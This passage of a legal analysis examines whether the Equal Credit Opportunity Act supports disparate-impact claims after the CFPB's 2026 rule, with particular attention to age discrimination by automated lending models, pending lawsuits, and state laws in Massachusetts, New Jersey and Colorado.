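The opponents' best evidence outside the statute's text is the Senate committee's report on the 1976 amendments. The committee wrote that courts and agencies need not stop at a lender's motives and were also "free to look at the effects" of what it did. It added that *Griggs* and a later employment case, *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), should guide courts and agencies, especially on who has to prove what. The House committee's report has similar language.

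The reference to *Griggs* makes it hard to read the remark about effects as meaning only that an unequal result can be evidence of a hidden motive. The employer in *Griggs* lost without any finding of a bad motive.

The CFPB accepts that the House report is evidence for disparate impact, but says such material would carry more weight if the Act's wording were ambiguous. The Office of Legal Counsel finds "no evidence" anywhere in the legislative record that Congress meant to create disparate-impact liability, which is hard to reconcile with the Senate report.

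The office's argument about timing is stronger. Congress first made it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" in 1974, and the committees were writing two years later about amendments that mostly added new groups to the existing ban. Courts are wary of relying on one Congress to explain what an earlier one meant.

This argument is much weaker for age than for sex. Age became a prohibited basis only in 1976, through the same law that the Senate report accompanied. The committee also wrote that its remark about effects applied to all the grounds it discussed, including age. If a committee report can ever show what a law means, this one is relevant to age. The Office of Legal Counsel would answer that a report is not law, since Congress votes on the text, not the committee's explanation.

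Both sides also draw on language that Congress dropped in 1974. One draft defined discrimination as making "any invidious distinction". A witness warned that this might require proof of intent, which *Griggs* did not, and a subcommittee removed the phrase. A Senate draft instead covered any "arbitrary action" based on a characteristic attributable to sex or marital status. Congress dropped this definition too, and the Office of Legal Counsel treats its removal as evidence that the Act does not prohibit disparate impact. Legislators delete definitions for many reasons, so neither deletion is strong evidence.

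### How agencies and courts have read the Act

The Federal Reserve Board adopted the effects test in January 1977, less than a year after Congress passed the amendments. In 1994, the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies said in a joint statement that ECOA covers disparate impact. A court would normally give some respect to a long and consistent interpretation that began so soon after the law passed.

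It is uncertain how much respect courts will give the Board's interpretation. The Board's only stated reason was the legislative history, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. That decision also means the CFPB cannot expect a court to defer to its new interpretation.

*Loper Bright* also explains an apparent change of mind at the Justice Department. In February 2018, the Office of Legal Counsel emailed the CFPB that the bureau could reasonably read ECOA to cover disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The office now says it was answering a different question, because a reasonable reading is not necessarily the best one. Even so, the email shows that the government's own lawyers, who already knew about *Inclusive Communities*, did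 not think the text ruled out disparate impact.

In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court also relied on what Congress did after lower courts had interpreted the Fair Housing Act. By 1988, all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had decided that the Act covered disparate impact. Congress amended the Act that year and left the relevant words alone, which the Court took as approval. Opponents of the CFPB's rule make the same argument about ECOA, but the appeals courts have said much less about it. The CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel do not even agree on how to count the decisions:

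| Decision | CFPB | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| *Miller v. American Express* (Ninth Circuit, 1982) | Found that ECOA covers disparate impact, with little discussion | Said that intent was unnecessary, but the case was not about unequal effects |
| *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (Fifth Circuit, 1987) | Found that ECOA covers disparate impact, with little discussion | Assumed it without deciding |
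| *Midkiff v. Adams County Regional Water District* (Sixth Circuit, 2005) | Assumed it without deciding | Says that the Sixth Circuit has assumed it, citing a different 2005 case |
| *Garcia v. Johanns* (D.C. Circuit, 2006) | Assumed it without deciding | Assumed it, but implied that it would probably have disagreed |

*Miller* is the most favorable of these cases for applicants. American Express had canceled a woman's card after her husband died. The court held that she did not have to prove intent to discriminate, because the company had broken a specific rule in Regulation B. The Office of Legal Counsel is right that this differs from a claim based on approval rates. Unlike the widow, a 67-year-old challenging Larkfield's model would need statistics about other applicants.

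In *Garcia*, a case about farm loans, the D.C. Circuit observed that ECOA lacks the language about effects that appears in the employment discrimination laws. It did not have to decide whether that omission rules out disparate-impact claims.

Congress also failed to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have prevented applicants from winning on statistics without evidence that the lender intended to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance counts this as support for reading the Act to prohibit disparate impact, since the sponsors presumably thought that it already did. But most bills fail, often for reasons unrelated to their merits. The CFPB adds that a few isolated amendments to ECOA do not show that Congress approved of what lower courts had said.

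In *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Fifth Circuit to hold that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Jones Day (2026), the law firm that represented the Chamber, says the brief argued that courts had wrongly relied on legislative history from after the Act's passage. On August 4, 2026, the court ruled for the defendants on the disparate-impact claim, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber says the court found that the trial judge had not abused his discretion, but does not claim that the court adopted the Chamber's reading of ECOA.

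The CFPB will probably win on this question if a court gives the Act's wording as much weight as the Supreme Court now does. The opponents' best chance is to persuade a court to take the holding on section 805(a) at face value, and that the 1976 reports confirm that reading.

### The constitutional argument and age

The CFPB also argues that its reading avoids a constitutional problem. A lender that fears liability for unequal results may manage those results by group. If the law pushes lenders to treat individual applicants differently because of race, the government may be violating equal protection. The agency cites *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down racial preferences in college admissions. Opponents reply that the case was not about disparate impact, and that a lender can approve more people from one group without turning away others.

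The second reply is not always true. Larkfield's alternative model, for example, approved 140 more applicants aged 62 or over and 140 fewer applicants under 30. But the constitutional argument hardly applies here, because the groups differ by age.

The CFPB raises its concern only about "certain ECOA-protected classes" and gives race, national origin and sex as examples. The Constitution protects much less against distinctions based on age. In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made uniformed state police officers retire at 50. It held that older people are not a suspect class, meaning a group for which courts review unequal treatment by the government especially strictly, partly because everyone who lives a normal lifespan grows old. A law that distinguishes by age therefore needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose.

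ECOA already distinguishes by age more openly than the effects test would. A statistically sound scoring system must give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as any younger group, even if its data support giving them fewer. If Congress can require that, it can presumably require Larkfield to justify an income band that excludes many of these older applicants.

The CFPB also worries that disparate-impact liability would conflict with the Act's purpose by leading lenders to consider traits that the Act tells them to ignore. This worry is also weaker for older applicants, because the Act already lets lenders openly favor people aged 62 or over. It has more force for a 24-year-old, whom lenders generally may not favor for being young.

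An older applicant might therefore ask a court to recognize disparate-impact claims for age alone. The Act's wording makes this difficult because a single phrase bans discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. In *Clark v. Martinez* (2005), an immigration case, the Supreme Court refused to give the same statutory words different meanings for different groups of people, even though the constitutional problem affected only some of them. If a court read ECOA narrowly because of concerns about race, the same reading would normally apply to age.

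Before a court could rely on constitutional doubts to interpret the Act, it would have to find the Act ambiguous, because judges may not use such doubts to rewrite a clear law. The CFPB thinks the text clearly supports its position, so the constitutional argument is only a fallback. Older applicants could lose because of a constitutional problem that does not arise in their own cases.

### The two lawsuits against the rule

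The National Fair Housing Alliance, a nonprofit, sued the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, in the federal district court in Washington on May 27, 2026. Another nonprofit, Rise Economy, and two companies that test lending models for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, joined the suit. The companies say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on such tests. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is one of three organizations representing the plaintiffs, according to a National Fair Housing Alliance statement (2026).

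The plaintiffs want the court to set aside the whole rule, including its changes on special purpose credit programs and on statements that discourage people from applying. The National Fair Housing Alliance makes several kinds of claim:

- The rule contradicts ECOA and exceeds the CFPB's authority.
- The CFPB acted arbitrarily, because it identified no concrete problem with the old rule and did not properly weigh the costs of the new one.
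- The CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and did not convene the panel of small businesses that the law requires for some rules.
- Vought has no lawful authority to run the CFPB, so it cannot issue rules under him.

The CFPB answered some of these objections in the rule. It considers the 64,500 comments proof that people had enough time, and it did not convene a panel because it had certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses. The number of comments shows that many people could respond, but not that they had time to gather evidence. The alliance, which is a party to the case, used four language models to sort the comments and reports that 96 percent of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. A court will care more about whether the CFPB answered the important objections than about how many people made them.

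The effect of a decision would depend on its grounds as well as on who won. If the judge found only that the CFPB had followed the wrong procedure, the old effects test would return to Regulation B, but whether the Act supports it would remain unsettled. The agency could then repeat the process and adopt the same rule again. A decision that ECOA covers disparate impact would be much harder to undo. The judge might also strike down only part of the rule, since the CFPB wrote it so that each part could survive without the others.

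The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21 as planned. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case on written motions and the rulemaking record. The plaintiffs' first brief was due on September 29 and the CFPB's on November 10. The plaintiffs' reply is due on December 22 and the CFPB's final brief on January 12, 2027. A decision before then is unlikely. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

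The National Urban League and a co-plaintiff filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. It challenges the same three parts of the rule, as Rouzer explains. The federal government normally has 60 days to respond to a complaint, so its answer may not come until the end of December. An appeal in the Massachusetts case would go to the First Circuit, which decided none of the four cases in the table, while an appeal in the Washington case would go to the D.C. Circuit, where *Garcia* somewhat favors the CFPB. If the two courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the question.

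## State law, the Fair Housing Act and who can still sue

Suppose Larkfield's new model rejects a 67-year-old woman's application in December 2026, while the suits against the CFPB's rule are still pending. The model does not use her age, and she has no evidence that anyone at Larkfield wanted fewer older customers. She objects that it approves 45% of applicants aged 62 or over and 60% of younger ones, when Larkfield could narrow the gap at little cost. The CFPB and the FTC no longer act on complaints like hers. She can still sue Larkfield herself, but her chances depend on which law she uses and when she was refused.

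### The Fair Housing Act does not cover age

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Act applies to mortgages and to loans for repairing or improving a home, so it could cover a $10,000 loan from Larkfield for a new roof, but not one for a vacation.

The Fair Housing Act does not ban discrimination by age. It originally covered race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988, according to a history cited in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. Familial status mainly means having children under 18 at home. In the Philadelphia study of refinancing, the gap in rejections was larger for people aged 70 and over than for Black applicants, but only the racial gap could support a claim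 under the Fair Housing Act.

An older applicant might try to rely on a trait that the Act lists, since many older people are women or have disabilities. Suppose a mortgage lender receives the same 10,000 applications as Larkfield and approves the same shares of older and younger applicants. Women make up 60% of its older applicants and half of its younger ones. If approval depends only on age, the lender approves 56.5% of women and 57.5% of men, a ratio of 0.98. If 40% of the older applicants and 10% of the younger ones have a disability, it approves 52.5% of disabled applicants and 57.9% of the rest, a ratio of 0.91. Both ratios are above the limits of 0.80 and 0.90, although the ratio by age is 0.75.

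The Fair Housing Act is more useful against a practice that directly affects a group it protects. For example, if a mortgage lender counted disability benefits at less than their full value, a disabled applicant could challenge the practice whether they were 30 or 67.

### Suing under ECOA

The 2026 rule does not stop the 67-year-old from suing Larkfield under ECOA. The judge would decide independently whether the Act covers disparate impact. The FTC acknowledges that some district courts have accepted such claims but says no appeals court has, while the CFPB says two appeals courts have.

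The applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act raised the limit from two years. But Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep records of a consumer's application for only 25 months, unless it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit. If she waits three years, Larkfield may have lawfully discarded the applications she needs to prove the gap in approval rates.

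Larkfield's own tests could be valuable evidence. Regulation B keeps some voluntary tests confidential to encourage lenders to look for violations. Under the Federal Reserve Board's version of the regulation, this protection covers only tests that create information a lender could not get from its loan files. Larkfield calculates approval rates by age from the dates of birth in its files, so someone suing the lender could probably obtain the results. Larkfield would have a stronger claim to confidentiality if it had tested a language model with invented applications that differed only in age.

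This adds to the risk of testing for a lender that does not plan to act on the results. But the confidentiality rule also requires a lender to correct any likely violation that a protected test reveals. If Larkfield found that its language model penalized people for being 67, it could not keep that evidence secret without correcting the problem.

### Lenders that rely on the 2026 rule

Even if a court decides that ECOA covers disparate impact, the applicant may still lose. Section 706(e) of the Act, reproduced in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), protects a lender from liability for anything it does or fails to do "in good faith in conformity with any official rule, regulation, or interpretation" of the CFPB. The protection lasts even if the CFPB later withdraws the rule or a court finds it invalid.

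The date of the refusal therefore matters a great deal:

| When Larkfield refuses her | Can Larkfield rely on the 2026 rule? |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | No, because the rule had not taken effect and Regulation B still contained the effects test |
| December 2026 | Probably, even if a court later strikes down the rule |
| After a court has struck down the rule | Probably not |

The stronger argument, which favors Larkfield, is that this protection fits the 2026 rule. Congress protected lenders that follow an official interpretation, and the CFPB has officially interpreted the Act to allow neutral practices that have unequal effects. Congress also protected omissions, which could include failing to look for a less discriminatory model. An applicant could argue that the protection does not fit because the rule does not tell lenders to use any particular model, so it is unclear what acting "in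 conformity" with it would mean.

The protection requires good faith, and the rule still forbids lenders from deliberately using proxies for age. A manager who penalized paper applications to avoid older customers could not claim to be following the rule.

It is less clear whether the protection would stop a judge from ordering Larkfield to change its model. Section 706(e) blocks "liability", and Larkfield could argue that this includes an order about future loans. An applicant could reply that once a court has rejected the CFPB's interpretation, Larkfield can no longer rely on it for future loans.

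These obstacles make such cases unattractive to lawyers. ECOA requires the lender to pay an applicant's legal costs only if she succeeds. Her lawyer would need to win on the meaning of the Act, prove the unequal effect with expert help, find a better model, and then overcome a defense that could bar damages.

Section 706(e) protects lenders only from liability under ECOA, so a lender that follows the CFPB's rule can still violate state law.

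### Car dealers

The 2026 rule did not change the Federal Reserve Board's separate Regulation B, which covers certain car dealers and still contained the effects test on July 17, 2026.

A single car loan can therefore come under two versions of the regulation. Suppose a bank's model approves a buyer for a $30,000 loan at 7%, and the dealer may add up to 2 percentage points and keep part of the extra interest. The dealer adds an average of 1.5 points for buyers aged 62 or over and 0.8 points for younger buyers, so older buyers pay about $210 more on average in the first year. The dealer's pricing policy comes under the Board's text and could be illegal because of this effect, even if nobody considered the buyers' ages. The bank's scoring model comes under the CFPB's text, which does not allow claims based on effect alone.

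If the dealer's staff charged older buyers more because of their age, that would be disparate treatment under either version. Under the Board's comments, disparate treatment is illegal whether or not the lender consciously intends to discriminate. A salesperson who habitually quoted retired customers higher rates because he assumed they would not haggle could not defend the practice by saying he meant no harm.

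Dealers would also find it harder than banks to use section 706(e). That section protects those who follow the CFPB's rules, but the CFPB's Regulation B does not govern these dealers. A dealer could argue that the CFPB has interpreted the Act itself, which applies to everyone, but the text that governs these dealers contains the opposite interpretation.

Buyers can cite the Board's text, but it does not guarantee them a claim, because a judge who read the Act as the CFPB does would not enforce a regulation that went beyond it. The text also does not show that the Board still holds the view it adopted in 1977, because the document has not been fully updated. It still gives applicants only two years to sue, although Congress changed that limit in 2010.

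### How federal agencies have withdrawn

In its spring 2026 report to Congress, the CFPB said it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing the law, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes this as putting part of the rule into practice before it took effect. The focus on direct evidence is narrower than the law requires, since applicants can also prove intent with indirect evidence.

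The FTC issued its statement on disparate impact on August 7, 2026, after similar moves by the CFPB, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Justice Department, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). Both FTC commissioners voted for it. When the FTC announced the policy, it said it was also easing the obligations in earlier settlements with two car dealership groups and a person formerly associated with a third, because those cases had relied on statistical evidence of disparate impact.

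The commissioners reasoned that Congress never authorized the FTC to bring disparate-impact claims, and that such claims are harmful and push businesses toward racial balancing. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that their reading of ECOA closely follows the CFPB's.

Most of the policy objections concern race. For example, the commissioners criticize guessing people's race from their surnames and addresses, which is unnecessary when testing for effects by age. But their objection that almost every policy affects some groups differently applies to age too, perhaps with more force, since income, savings and credit history change over a lifetime. They consider the business-need defense too weak in practice to solve this problem.

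The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment claims under ECOA, and the commissioners have said this includes claims of age discrimination. But the new policy leaves out claims like the one against Asbury, a dealership group the FTC had accused of discriminating against Black and Latino customers. The FTC dropped that ECOA claim because it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only on a theory of disparate impact.

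The FTC has also stopped arguing that discrimination can be an "unfair" business practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, a position its majority had taken from 2022. That section does not list protected groups, so a future commission might have used it against lending practices that affect age groups unequally. But a federal court in Texas rejected a similar theory from the CFPB in 2023, and no court ruled on the FTC's version.

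A later commission could reverse the FTC's policy statement. Lenders could not use the statement as a defense, because the FTC wrote that it gives nobody any rights and does not override state law. The CFPB's rule would still protect lenders under section 706(e).

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

State officials can enforce their states' discrimination and consumer protection laws, and the Dodd-Frank Act lets them enforce some federal ones. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest used models to decide who got a loan and on what terms.

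One of the inputs at issue was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment record, but 4% of borrowers from the first graduate's college have defaulted, compared with 12% from the second's. A lender whose model uses this input can charge the second graduate more, or refuse her, because other borrowers from her college defaulted. The state alleged that, for one of Earnest's products, the input was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Upstart had faced a similar complaint in 2020.

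Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. The state argued that the rule risked a disparate impact by national origin, according to *Disparate Impact Lives*, an analysis by Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) from the law firm Paul Hastings.

The state's other allegations concerned how Earnest built and managed its models:

- It did not test them for disparate impact.
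- It trained them on arbitrary decisions that employees had made at their own discretion.
- It sent rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.
- It lacked adequate policies for complying with fair lending law.

Under the settlement, Earnest must test all its AI underwriting models for fair lending problems and set up an internal team to oversee the testing. It may not use cohort default rates or school rankings as inputs, or automatically refuse noncitizens before evaluating their applications. It must also adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the attorney general.

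The state did not allege age discrimination, but much of its reasoning could apply to age. A lender that scored applicants by the average default rate of everyone who finished high school in the same year would judge a 67-year-old by her age group, much as Earnest judged graduates by their colleges. Training a model on employees' decisions could also hurt older applicants. If the British lender whose staff were too strict with older borrowers had trained a model to copy their decisions, the model would have been just as strict.

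The settlement is weaker evidence of what the law requires than a court decision, because no judge ruled on the allegations. The state also relied partly on ECOA, a year before the CFPB's rule took effect. For refusals since then, a lender could raise section 706(e) as a defense to the ECOA claims, but it would still have to answer those under Massachusetts law. As Gray and colleagues advised lenders at the time, disparate impact remained a risk because states and private plaintiffs could still pursue it.

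### What states may require

Regulation B generally allows state laws that protect applicants more than ECOA does, but it limits them on age. A state may not prohibit a lender from considering age in a statistically sound scoring system or from favoring an applicant aged 62 or over.

If a state banned all use of age in credit scores, Larkfield could therefore still give 10 points to applicants under 25 and 30 points to those aged 62 or over. The result should be different if the state required lenders to justify neutral features that exclude many older people, because that law would not stop Larkfield from scoring age itself. A state claim would be harder to resolve if a 24-year-old argued that a lawful deduction for her age had an unjustified effect on young people. Allowing that claim would come close to banning what Regulation B requires states to allow.

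The U.S. Code requires an applicant with valid claims under both ECOA and state law to choose one when she seeks damages for the same violation. While the 2026 rule is in force, state law would usually be the better choice if it covers unequal effects by age.

### New Jersey's rule

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on December 15, 2025. The rule covers home lending, among other areas, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). The officials have also named credit history and minimum income requirements, both of which are correlated with age, as practices the rule can cover.

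The rule may still be of little use to older borrowers. New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination lists protected traits separately for different activities, and its section on lending appears to omit age. If so, a 67-year-old could not use the rule directly to challenge a mortgage lender's income requirement as age discrimination, although another applicant might use it to challenge the same requirement as race discrimination. The 67-year-old would have to bring her claim under another part of the law, such as its ban on refusing to do business with someone.

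The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents more than 2,000 companies, sued to block the rule in federal court on September 3, 2026. It claims that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides it. The association objects to several parts of the rule:

- A challenger can use national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
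- The challenger does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

These are the association's descriptions, and no judge had ruled on its claims when it filed the suit. The third point would matter most to a lender like Larkfield, which would have to explain why it had not adopted the model it already knows would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.88.

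The association argues that the safest way to comply is to make decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. That argument would be much weaker against a similar rule about age, because lenders may openly favor applicants aged 62 or over.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 law on AI seemed likely to go further than New Jersey's rule. It would have required businesses that use AI for important decisions, including lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined that term to include unlawful differences in how the use of AI affects people of different ages.

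The state has since amended the law. Starting in January 2027, lenders will have to show rejected applicants the data that AI used. Applicants could then learn that a model had used their graduation year or email provider, which might not appear among the principal reasons that ECOA requires lenders to give. The new duty would not by itself make an unequal effect illegal.

The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that criticized Colorado's original law by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not cancel a state law on its own. Congress would have to pass a statute overriding the state law, or a court would have to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

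### Cases about automated decisions and age

Private plaintiffs have brought disparate-impact claims over automated underwriting, but the best-known case concerns race. CNN reported in December 2023 that Navy Federal Credit Union had approved more than 75% of white applicants for a common type of home loan in 2022 and fewer than half of Black applicants. Borrowers sued, blaming a partly automated underwriting process. In May 2024, a federal judge in Virginia dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination but let their disparate-impact claim proceed.

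The ruling shows why the difference between the two doctrines matters when applicants cannot see inside a model. The borrowers could point to a large gap in approvals but had no evidence that anyone intended it. They could also rely on the Fair Housing Act because the case involved mortgages and race. Older borrowers with the same kind of evidence about age would have only ECOA and any state law that covered them.

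Regulators have acted on age discrimination in credit scoring at least once. In October 2012, the CFPB and other agencies ordered American Express companies to refund about $85 million to roughly 250,000 customers for a range of violations. One was age discrimination by an American Express bank, whose scoring system treated applicants for new accounts differently based on their age. The refunds covered much more than this violation, so they do not show how much it cost applicants. The case concerned disparate treatment because the system used age itself, and regulators could still bring a similar case under the 2026 rule.
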